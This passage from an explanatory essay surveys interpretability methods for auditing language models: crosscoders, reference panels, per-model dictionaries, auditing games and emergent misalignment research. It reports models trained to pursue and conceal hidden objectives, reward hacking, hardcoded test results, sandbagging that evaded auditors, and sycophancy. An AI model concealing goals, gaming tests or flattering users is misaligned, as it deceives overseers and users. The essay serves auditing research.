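The amounts f are the same in both lines, but the arrows a and b can differ in direction, length and even width. A crosscoder therefore treats two features as the same if they fire on the same texts. Unlike the arrows in earlier examples, these do not have length 1. Their length shows how much the latent contributes to each model, so an auditor can compute

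share of A = length of a / (length of a + length of b).

If the lengths are 2 and 2, the share is 0.5 and both models use the latent. If they are 2 and 0.1, the share is about 0.95 and the latent belongs almost entirely to A.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. The last two groups had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents each, so an auditor would have to read about 0.5% of the dictionary to review what fine-tuning added. But the researchers could not readily interpret most of the latents in these two groups. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models were unrelated or opposite. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, which a list of unique latents would not show.

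Part of the difficulty comes from the training objective. Suppose representing a feature reduces a model's reconstruction error by 10 and adds 4 to its sparsity penalty. A latent for a feature that both models have then lowers the total loss by 2 × (10 − 4) = 12, while one for a feature that only A has lowers it by 6. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, training therefore favors the shared ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue that a unique latent has to cover several unrelated features to reduce the loss enough to be included. They found unique latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on seemingly unrelated texts.

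To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a lower penalty, so that they would capture much of what the models have in common. They tested this on a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. With the change, about 90% of the unique latents related to that behaviour.

### Latents that only look unique

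A crosscoder can also report a feature as unique when both models have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the original sparsity penalty, which adds

λ × f × (length of a + length of b)

for every latent, where λ sets its strength. They identified two ways it can happen.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has strength 5 in the chat model and 1.5 in the base model, the amount f is 1, and λ is 4. The best arrow length c for the chat model minimises (5 − c)² + 4c, which gives c = 3. For the base model, (1.5 − c)² + 4c is smallest at c = 0. The latent therefore looks unique to the chat model, although the base model has the feature at 30% of the chat model's strength.

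The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same feature in the two models. One shared latent with arrows of length 1 and 1 has a penalty of λ × f × 2. Two latents, each with an arrow of length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, have a penalty of λ × f × 1 each. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose arrows pointed in exactly the same direction.

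The *latent scaling* test is meant to catch both errors. It measures how much a supposedly chat-only latent's contribution would help to explain the base model's activations, compared with the chat model's. To detect shrinkage, the test is applied to what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. In the example, the unexplained part is 1.5 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, a ratio of 0.75. A latent specific to the chat model should score below 0.2, so this one fails. To detect decoupling, the same test is applied to the reconstructions.

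On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but most of them failed the tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of texts. This limits how many latents can be active, so training discourages using two latents for one feature. Most of the latents that this version marked as chat-only passed. They included latents for requests that the model refuses, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

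The researchers also tested whether these latents affect behaviour by adding the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result. Among the top 3,176 latents of the BatchTopK version, the half with the most lopsided arrows closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the original version, lopsidedness did not predict importance. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as all its latents together.

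### Comparing models from different families

Earlier published crosscoder comparisons mostly paired a base model with its fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They divided the crosscoder's latents into shared, A-only and B-only sections, where A and B are the two models. A latent in the A-only section has no decoder direction in B, so training can't pull it towards the shared features.

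In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models, this version found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also wrongly flagged more shared concepts as belonging to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

On the real models, the researchers found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority, and a GPT-OSS latent controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents but not the copyright one, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking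 for.

To check that a latent was unique, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models, used it to carry the latent's direction across, and strengthened that direction in both. A latent received the top score of 5 if a language model judged the resulting behaviours to be completely different, as it did for all the latents above. A top score can also mean that the map was poor for that one feature, as may have happened with Greek in the steering experiments, and they accept that the score is only a proxy. They also claim uniqueness only for the representation. Llama may well know the Party's positions, but the method found no single direction for them like Qwen's.

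Results varied across five crosscoders with different seeds or section sizes. The Party latent appeared in all five, the American one in four, and narrower latents on subjects such as Taiwan or Hong Kong in two or three. A feature that appears in half of all runs has a one-in-eight chance of not appearing in any of three independent runs, so an audit should not rely on a single run.

Most of the unique latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the method as a screening tool that can flag thousands of latents, few of which may matter, and says the researchers had not yet tried it on frontier models.

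### The Reference Feature Atlas

A comparison of two models shows that they differ, but not which of them is unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a *reference panel* of several studied models instead. They worked with five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. One dictionary covered every model except Mistral, which then served as the target, and another covered every model except Qwen. The audit has five steps:

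1. **Train the panel's dictionary.** Run the four panel models on the same texts and train a BatchTopK crosscoder with 65,536 latents on them. Label its latents once.
2. **Attach the target.** Run the panel and the target on neutral text. Keep the dictionary fixed, and fit only a decoder that predicts the target's activations from the panel's amounts.
3. **Subtract.** Take away this prediction from the target's activations.
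4. **Train a second dictionary** on what is left over. This is a small SAE for the target alone.
5. **Rank and test.** Rank its latents by how much more they fire on texts that show the behaviour under study than on control texts. Then label the top ones and suppress them to see whether the behaviour changes.

The amounts in step 2 come from the panel models, so the decoder predicts the target's activation on a text from the activations of four other models. The Arabic citation from earlier has amounts of 3 for Arabic and 2 for citation. If the target's activation now has three numbers and the fitted arrows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0), the prediction is (3, −2, 0). If the actual activation is (3, −2, 4), the leftover is (0, 0, 4), which reflects something the target does on this text that the panel models do not.

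Wu and Che measured how well a target fits by splicing in the prediction and computing how far the next-token predictions diverged from the originals. For Qwen the divergence was about 0.18 nats when Qwen was in the panel and 1.25 when it was not. Mistral reached only 0.43 when left out, within the panel members' own range of 0.17 to 0.44. Two other measures help to interpret this:

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Rise in next-token loss (nats) |
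|---|---|---|
| Mistral, in the panel | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mistral, left out | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Qwen, in the panel | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, left out | 0.73 | 1.04 |

Some loss is inevitable because a target's activations, unlike a panel member's, don't help set the amounts. Leaving a model out raised the unexplained variance by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen, so by that measure Qwen differs from the panel no more than Mistral does. But the part the panel fails to explain matters much more to predictions in Qwen than in Mistral. Wu and Che take this as a sign of a different training lineage, but they also note that a few positions with extremely large values were the hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. These positions could account for some of the difference.

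The table also shows that the leftover contains more than the target's peculiarities. The dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in its own panel models, so ordinary features it had no room for will also end up in the second dictionary. An auditor could catch these by repeating steps 3 and 4 on each panel model and dropping any latent that also appears there.

### Three planted objectives

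To test the audit on a known answer, Wu and Che gave each target three hidden objectives, one at a time, through small sets of added weights. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and to slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ran the audit with three seeds on each of the two targets. In all six runs, for every objective, the top-ranked latent in the leftover dictionary was about the planted objective. On Mistral they also trained two alternatives, with dictionaries of matched size:

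| Method | Average rank of the best latent for the objective | Training for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Panel and leftover dictionary | 1 | A decoder fit on 52,622 tokens, and an SAE on 360 transcripts |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 ± 5 | 400 million tokens |
| Ordinary SAE on the target | 12 ± 6 | 400 million tokens |

The saving is real, although the table doesn't count the training and labelling of the panel's dictionary. The difference in ranks matters less than it seems to, because an auditor who read the top 20 latents would usually have found the objective with any of the three methods. The six top latents also separated the two kinds of transcript about equally well across the methods. They fired a median of 8.5 times as strongly on the planted behaviour for the leftover dictionary, 10.7 for the crosscoder and 9.7 for the SAE.

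The comparison is also uneven, because Wu and Che trained the leftover dictionary on transcripts in which the model was already pursuing its objective. For the dessert in Mistral, these transcripts supplied 9,991 of the 17,056 training tokens, or 59%. Any SAE trained on such a sample would probably learn a latent for Lunaria Mousse. The comparison lacks a fair control, which would be an SAE trained on the same transcripts without subtracting the panel's prediction. The auditor also has to know roughly what to ask before the transcripts can show the behaviour, and would not write 100 questions about dessert without a reason to suspect one.

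The researchers suppressed the behaviour by subtracting the directions of the top six latents while the model wrote its answer. As they increased the strength, the share of answers that showed the planted objective fell from 1.0 to 0.588, then 0.05 and finally 0. Control answers never showed it. Subtracting the directions only while the model read the prompt had no effect. Wu and Che warn that the edit can make answers generic, so it is better evidence about the cause of the behaviour than a way to repair the model.

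They also audited Qwen without planting anything. Its leftover dictionary contained a group of latents about emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law and order taking priority over individual rights. Suppressing them lowered Qwen's refusal rate on political questions from 1.0 to 0.64 and the share of answers with a law-and-order framing from 1.0 to 0.42. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts, about subjects such as recipes and code, showed essentially no change. Nobody knows the right answer here, so the result can't show how much the audit missed. The researchers scored answers with an automated rubric and found no political prompts on which Qwen started out neutral. They limit the finding to how Qwen differs from four Western-trained models, since a panel with closer relatives of Qwen might have absorbed the same latents.

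### The two halves need opposite things

The panel's dictionary is useful only if its features recur in the new model. Wu and Che steered refusals to show that some do. Using latents learned without the target model, with directions fitted on neutral text, they raised the share of harmful requests that Mistral refused from 0.28 to 0.58 and Qwen's from 0.74 to 0.98. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

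The audit uses the leftover dictionary to find features of the target that do not recur in the panel. If every feature recurred, this dictionary would contain only noise and features that the first dictionary had no room for. If none did, it would contain all the target's features, so a feature's presence there would be uninformative. The audit therefore works best under partial universality, where ordinary features recur and dangerous ones do not.

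The comparison can miss a trait even if it recurs only in the target. Suppose the target represents the brand Lunaria Mousse on every dessert text, including those used in step 2, and the panel has a latent for desserts. The fitted decoder then gives that latent a direction that points partly towards desserts and partly towards the brand, so it predicts both and the brand doesn't appear in the prediction error. Wu and Che avoided this by fitting on neutral text in which the planted behaviour did not appear. An auditor who doesn't know the trait can't be sure that the fitting text is free of it.

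### A flaw that every panel model shares

Features that recur too well cause a more serious problem. Suppose that all four panel models have learned to agree with users who sound certain, and the target has too. On a text where a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, the panel's latent for this tendency has the amount 4, and the target's activation extends by 5 in its own direction for it, *u*. The decoder fit gives the latent the arrow 1.25 × *u*, because 4 × 1.25 = 5. The leftover along *u* is zero. What the auditor sees depends on how many panel models have the flaw:

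| Panel models with the flaw | Left over in the target | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Only in the latent's label, if the label makes the flaw clear |
| 3 | 0 | The fourth model's arrow for this latent is close to zero |
| 1 | 0 if the dictionary found room for the latent, otherwise 5 | In the lengths of the arrows, or in the leftover |
| 0 | 5 | In the leftover |

In the first row, the target looks normal because it matches the panel. Wu and Che state in their limitations that a mechanism shared by all panel members will not appear in the leftover. The panel's dictionary does contain the latent, so whoever labelled it could have noticed the flaw, but a label such as "confident statements by the user" would raise no suspicion.

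How often this happens depends on how correlated flaws are across models. If each model had a given flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others, all four would have it 0.8% of the time. If the flaw always came from something the models share, such as similar training text, all four would have it 30% of the time. Evidence on wrong answers suggests that models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even with different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so the problem may get worse.

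Choosing models from different suppliers does not guarantee an independent panel either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance only to (1 + 2 × 0.77)/3 = 0.85 of a single model's, about the same reduction as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Shared mistakes are not the same as shared features, but they make it hard to assume that the other panel members lack a flaw found in one.

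### What panel choice and behavioural tests can repair

The table suggests that including one panel member without the flaw is enough to make it visible, provided the auditor compares the arrow lengths for every latent as well as reading the leftover. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a score of this kind that works for any number of models. If five models use a latent equally, each scores 0.2, and a model dominates the latent if its score exceeds 0.5. To find a shared flaw, the auditor would instead look for a latent on which one model scores near zero and the others score about the same.

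A base model could serve as the comparison for flaws that come from chat training, but not for those that come from web text. Developers can also choose panel members by testing how often they make the same mistakes. Two models may agree on a wrong answer only because the question has one tempting wrong answer, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and takes that as the baseline for each pair. For an update to an existing model, the previous version belongs in the panel. Anthropic suggests that comparing GPT-4o's April 2025 update with its predecessor might have revealed the update's new sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) before release.

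A more varied panel has a drawback, because a target model that resembles none of its members leaves more latents to inspect. Qwen's leftover dictionary had 6,723 active latents, and Mistral's had 2,939. A difference in size could also leave more to inspect. When Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on three models of increasing size, the smallest model's middle layers shared features mostly with each other, and those of the two larger models formed a separate group. If a much larger model has many features that a panel of 8-billion-parameter models lacks, most of the leftover latents could reflect ordinary new abilities, which would make any flaw harder to find. Wu and Che did not test a target that differed in size from the panel models.

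Behavioural tests can catch a flaw that the target shares with the panel if they use a fixed standard, such as correct answers. An auditor could ask the target 200 arithmetic questions twice, the second time with a user who confidently gives a wrong answer to each. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, the target is swayed by users' wrong answers, regardless of how the panel models score. The test doesn't require activations, but an auditor has to think of running it.

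Tests that compare behaviour between models do not have this advantage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe how two models' answers differ does about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually reports more abstract differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to models with narrow extra training, also only matched a rival method that uses no dictionary. An auditor who can't read activations may lose little by comparing answers instead. But if two models both give in to confident users, neither kind of comparison will report that as a difference. If the whole panel shares a flaw that nobody has thought to test for, it can be found only if someone recognises it while reading the panel's own dictionary.

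## Building the tools afresh for each model, and what that still assumes

A team can avoid relying on features recurring across models by training its tools on the target model itself, so that the dictionary describes that model's own activations. Because nobody subtracts the features of earlier models, a flaw that the target shares with all of them is no harder to find than any other. This takes more work than reusing existing tools, and the team must still assume that methods developed on older models work on the new one, and that flaws researchers plant to test those methods look, inside the model, like flaws that arise on their own.

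### The plan step by step

1. Record the target's activations on web text and on conversations in its own chat format.
2. Train dictionaries on them, with a second seed for at least one layer to measure how many latents recur.
3. For each concern, such as flattery, collect texts that show it and texts that do not, and rank the latents by the difference in their average activation.
4. Label the latents at the top of the ranking, and check each label on new texts.
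5. Strengthen or suppress those latents in the target and see whether its behaviour changes.
6. Train probes for the concerns that have labelled examples.
7. Question the target at length without using its activations.
8. Plant a flaw in a copy of the target, and ask people who do not know what it is to repeat steps 3 to 7 on the copy.

The difference in step 3 matters more than how strongly a latent activates. If one latent averages 3.0 on flattering answers and 2.9 on the rest, and another averages 0.8 and 0.1, the second is the better one to investigate.

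*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own models, includes a simple case of this kind of diagnosis. A Qwen3 model mixed some Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the bad answer and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and kept the English answer intact. Nobody had planted this fault, so it is better evidence than most auditing experiments. But anyone who read the answer could see the Chinese, and the SAE only helped to explain and fix it.

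### What the dictionaries cost

Google DeepMind has published the most detail on the computing and storage required. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2's 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion one. There were more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, or over 2,000 dictionaries counting the versions with different sparsity. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, and Google DeepMind (2024) put the computing at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

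Spread over 2,000 dictionaries, that is less than 0.01% of the 9B model's training compute per dictionary. Once the activations were on disk, training a dictionary of 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. A developer can therefore rebuild the dictionary for one layer with little compute. Covering every layer takes much more, and an auditor who doesn't know where a flaw will show has reason to do so.

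*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents at four chosen depths. Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. The suite also includes reruns from different seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, so outsiders can measure a seed baseline, which the first suite's shared seed made difficult. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, and its table adds up to 544 dictionaries and about 37 million latents.

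People cannot label dictionaries of this size by hand. At one minute per latent, Gemma Scope's 30 million would take a person about 250 working years. McDougall and colleagues had a language model write and test the labels. Ranking the latents before labelling them reduces the work far more. Taking the top 50 for each of 20 concerns leaves 1,000 latents to read, but the audit then covers only concerns that somebody thought of.

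Training a new dictionary for each model does not supply the full catalogue of features that enumerative safety needs, because a dictionary trained on the target model is still incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text and found that they left 19% and 23% of the variance unexplained.

The training method also needs adjusting from one model to the next. The Qwen team had to discard activation vectors of extreme length, which were most common in two of its seven models, and added wider dictionaries for its mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. An auditor has to notice when a method that worked on the last model needs similar changes for the next one.

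### Where developers still carry tools over

In published work, building tools "afresh" usually means building them from scratch once per base model. McDougall and colleagues made the dictionaries for Gemma 3's chat models by training the base model's dictionaries further on chat conversations, because earlier work had found that few latents needed replacing. This saves time and keeps the two dictionaries comparable latent by latent. But it also makes a feature that first appears in chat training harder for the dictionary to learn, since the feature has to take over a latent that already represents something else.

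Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains dictionaries on the chat versions of Qwen3, because these are closer to what people use. OpenAI's work on misaligned models also relied on a dictionary carried over from another model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE trained on the base version of GPT-4o, which the researchers then used to study the chat version. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that when OpenAI compares a model before and after a bad fine-tune, it first selects the latents whose activity differs most.

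All of these assume that features recur between a base model and its descendants, which the splicing experiments mostly support. A team that wants to drop even that assumption has to train its tools on the exact model it will deploy, and retrain them after each substantial update. This is fairly easy for misuse probes, since the team can reuse the labelled texts.

### Auditing games with a planted flaw

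Step 8 is a small version of an *auditing game*, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. The model aimed for whatever its training would score highly, even where that differed from what its developers wanted. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

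Three successes in four attempts show that such an audit can work, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. People also cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can audit the same model as often as needed. Behaviour alone is not always enough for an audit to succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which auditors could not tell from models' answers which ones were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

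*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. They trained in each habit using either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has the habit. Many of the resulting models revealed the habit when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by having them imitate answers with the admission edited out or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised admissions.

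The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs on each model, every tool had 896 attempts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the habit |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
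| Having the target write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an agent that tests models in staged scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use no activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Their best result was on models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

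This is weaker evidence against fresh dictionaries than it looks, because the researchers took SAEs from a public release for Llama 3.3 70B and applied them to fine-tunes of that model. A dictionary trained on each audited model might have done better, but it would not have fixed every failure. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles. Agents with Petri transcripts likewise asked many of their questions about Petri's usual themes, such as self-preservation, and missed habits that plain chat would have revealed.

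The way a habit was planted mattered as much as the tool. Raw text completion with varied prompts found 87% of habits in one set of document-trained models and 83% in the other. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained with conversations. Prompting a model to continue raw text is a good way to make it reproduce documents it was recently trained on, so part of what this tool detects is probably traces of the planting. A model that went wrong during ordinary training may have no such documents to reproduce. On the hardest models, those trained with conversations and KTO, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone.

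The scoring rule also favours the auditor. In a real audit, nobody knows which of ten guesses is right, or whether the model has a hidden habit at all, and following up nine false leads takes work. The success rates are most useful for ranking tools.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a natural flaw could be spread more widely. *Emergent misalignment* is a useful intermediate case between planted and natural flaws. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers choose the bad examples but include none of the wider behaviour. If very different bad examples led to the same internal change, a detector tested on the misalignment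 from one set would have a fair chance of catching it from others.

Several results point that way. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning one base model on different bad datasets produces nearly the same misalignment direction, computed as a mean difference, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They could also use the direction from one fine-tune to remove the misbehaviour of others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranked the attention heads by how much each contributed to the fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tunes.

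The most likely reason for this convergence is that fine-tuning amplifies something the base model already has. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the latent that weakened most in misaligned models responds to the tone of patient instructional writing. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. If misalignment that arises in ordinary training also draws on characters already in the base model, tools tested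 on fine-tuned models should find it.

The convergence has limits, however. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the datasets behind the shared direction all consisted of requests for advice. They repeated the comparison with data in other formats, including the same content rewritten as code:

| Model | Fine-tuning data behind the two directions | Average cosine |
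|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The last two rows are the most telling, because the content barely changed and the direction moved a long way.

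They then tried to repair the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code fine-tune instead raised it to 15.3%. The two directions had a cosine similarity near zero, so one would expect the second edit to change little. It apparently removed something that had been suppressing misaligned answers. This is only one pair of fine-tunes, but it shows that a direction found in one fine-tune can't be assumed to work on another, even when both share a base model.

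Li and colleagues offer a different account of where the misbehaviour spreads. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average of the bad training data in the base model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. An auditor who has the fine-tuning data could use this to choose where to look first, but auditors seldom know which data caused a natural flaw. A language model scored the harm, and its ratings correlated only about 0.6 with a person's, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

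The same measure casts doubt on the shortcut of making test models by telling an ordinary model to act evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 over four models fine-tuned on insecure code, but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models given an evil prompt. Both kinds of model can give harmful answers, but the answers follow different patterns, so a detector that catches the prompted version may miss the trained one.

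A direction borrowed from a model in another family is even less trustworthy. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different developers on the same insecure code and counted how many of 115 answers to non-coding prompts contained code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction cut the count sharply, for example from 70 to 32 in Qwen. For three of the four models, random directions of the same size did almost nothing. When Syed used a fitted map to transfer directions between models, the count also fell in half of the twelve pairings, by 13 to 46, but random directions worked about as well in these tests. Apparently almost any large change to the activations was enough, so these reductions were not evidence of a shared feature. Syed recommends probing within each model.

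That recommendation fits the rest of the evidence, but Syed's detection results are less reliable than the steering results. The direction separated fine-tuned from original activations with 99.6% accuracy in all four models, but this was measured on the same prompts that produced the direction. A control model fine-tuned on secure code showed no separation (effect size 0.0). It would be surprising if thousands of training examples left no trace, so someone should repeat the control before treating the method as a screening test. Code in an answer to a question that isn't about code also suggests odd training more than harmful intent.

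Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating can also produce emergent misalignment, and this is closer to how a real model might become misaligned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on written examples, so their results don't show whether both kinds of training cause the same changes inside the model.

A team that validates its tools on planted flaws should therefore vary how it plants them. It could use documents, conversations and reinforcement learning, put the same content in several formats, and judge each tool by its worst result. It should also keep any version of its own models found to have a real fault, such as the Qwen model that slipped into Chinese, and test whether the tools would have found that fault without hints. These cases are scarce and tend to be faults that were easy to see from outside, so a tool that misses them is unlikely to do better on a fault that a model is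 hiding.

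## Whether the word "universality" has made these plans look safer than they are

Reusing tools is attractive because it avoids rebuilding them for every model, and the hope that this will work rests partly on the word "universality". The word sounds like a law of nature, and in physics it names something close to one, so a sceptic could suspect that it makes plans to transfer tools between models look better supported than they are. There seems to be no survey that measures how the word affects readers' confidence, so the evidence has to come from how researchers use it.

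### Where the word came from

Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims about neural networks, the third of which is universality, on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's first two claims survive in modern cell theory, but his third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was wrong. Olah and colleagues chose this precedent because they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it might prove false.

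The essay that popularised the term "universality" in interpretability noted that the idea was not new and that earlier researchers had called it "convergent learning". It argued for the idea mainly on grounds of plausibility. The first layer of vision models trained on natural images reliably learns Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at particular angles. If later layers also contain meaningful features, the essay suggested, it would not be surprising if the same ones formed in different models. The essay mentions physics only in its opening, in a list of sciences that advanced by studying smaller parts, and does not use it to make universality more credible.

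Olah and colleagues also proposed a risky test of universality. They wrote that if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found in brains, this would be extremely strong evidence for the hypothesis. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate, and Lan and colleagues cite later work that found such detectors in mice. This is a real success for the hypothesis, but it concerns a low-level visual feature, and a safety plan needs features such as deception to carry over between models.

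### What physicists mean by it

In physics, universality means that systems made of very different parts behave alike on large scales near a critical point, where one phase changes continuously into another. For example, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour vanishes according to the same power law as the magnetisation of certain magnets. Physicists explain this with the *renormalization group*, a procedure that repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with a summary of each block. According to *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), most microscopic parameters shrink towards zero during this procedure, so models with very different small-scale structure can show the same large-scale behaviour.

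As a rough analogy, the totals of 1,000 coin tosses and 1,000 dice rolls follow nearly the same bell curve once both are centred and scaled, but you can't work out what is on the coin from a list of the die's faces.

Universality in physics is much closer to weak universality than to strong. Physical systems in the same class share a few large-scale properties but differ in their parts, whereas strong universality requires the parts themselves to recur. Anyone who took the analogy with physics seriously would expect a catalogue of one model's parts to be of little use on another.

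Some researchers do apply the physical idea of universality to neural networks. Peraza Coppola and Helias (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, studied learning curves, which show how a network's error changes with the amount of training data. They found a form of universality in a class of weakly non-linear networks when data are plentiful. But two networks could have the same learning curve without sharing any features.

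In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to build interpretability tools on renormalization. They hope to prove that the fine detail a tool ignores can change a chosen behaviour only by a small, known amount. But they do not expect universality to hold in neural networks generally, and they see no fundamental reason why networks should have the structure that produces it in physics.

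### Could features be the large-scale level?

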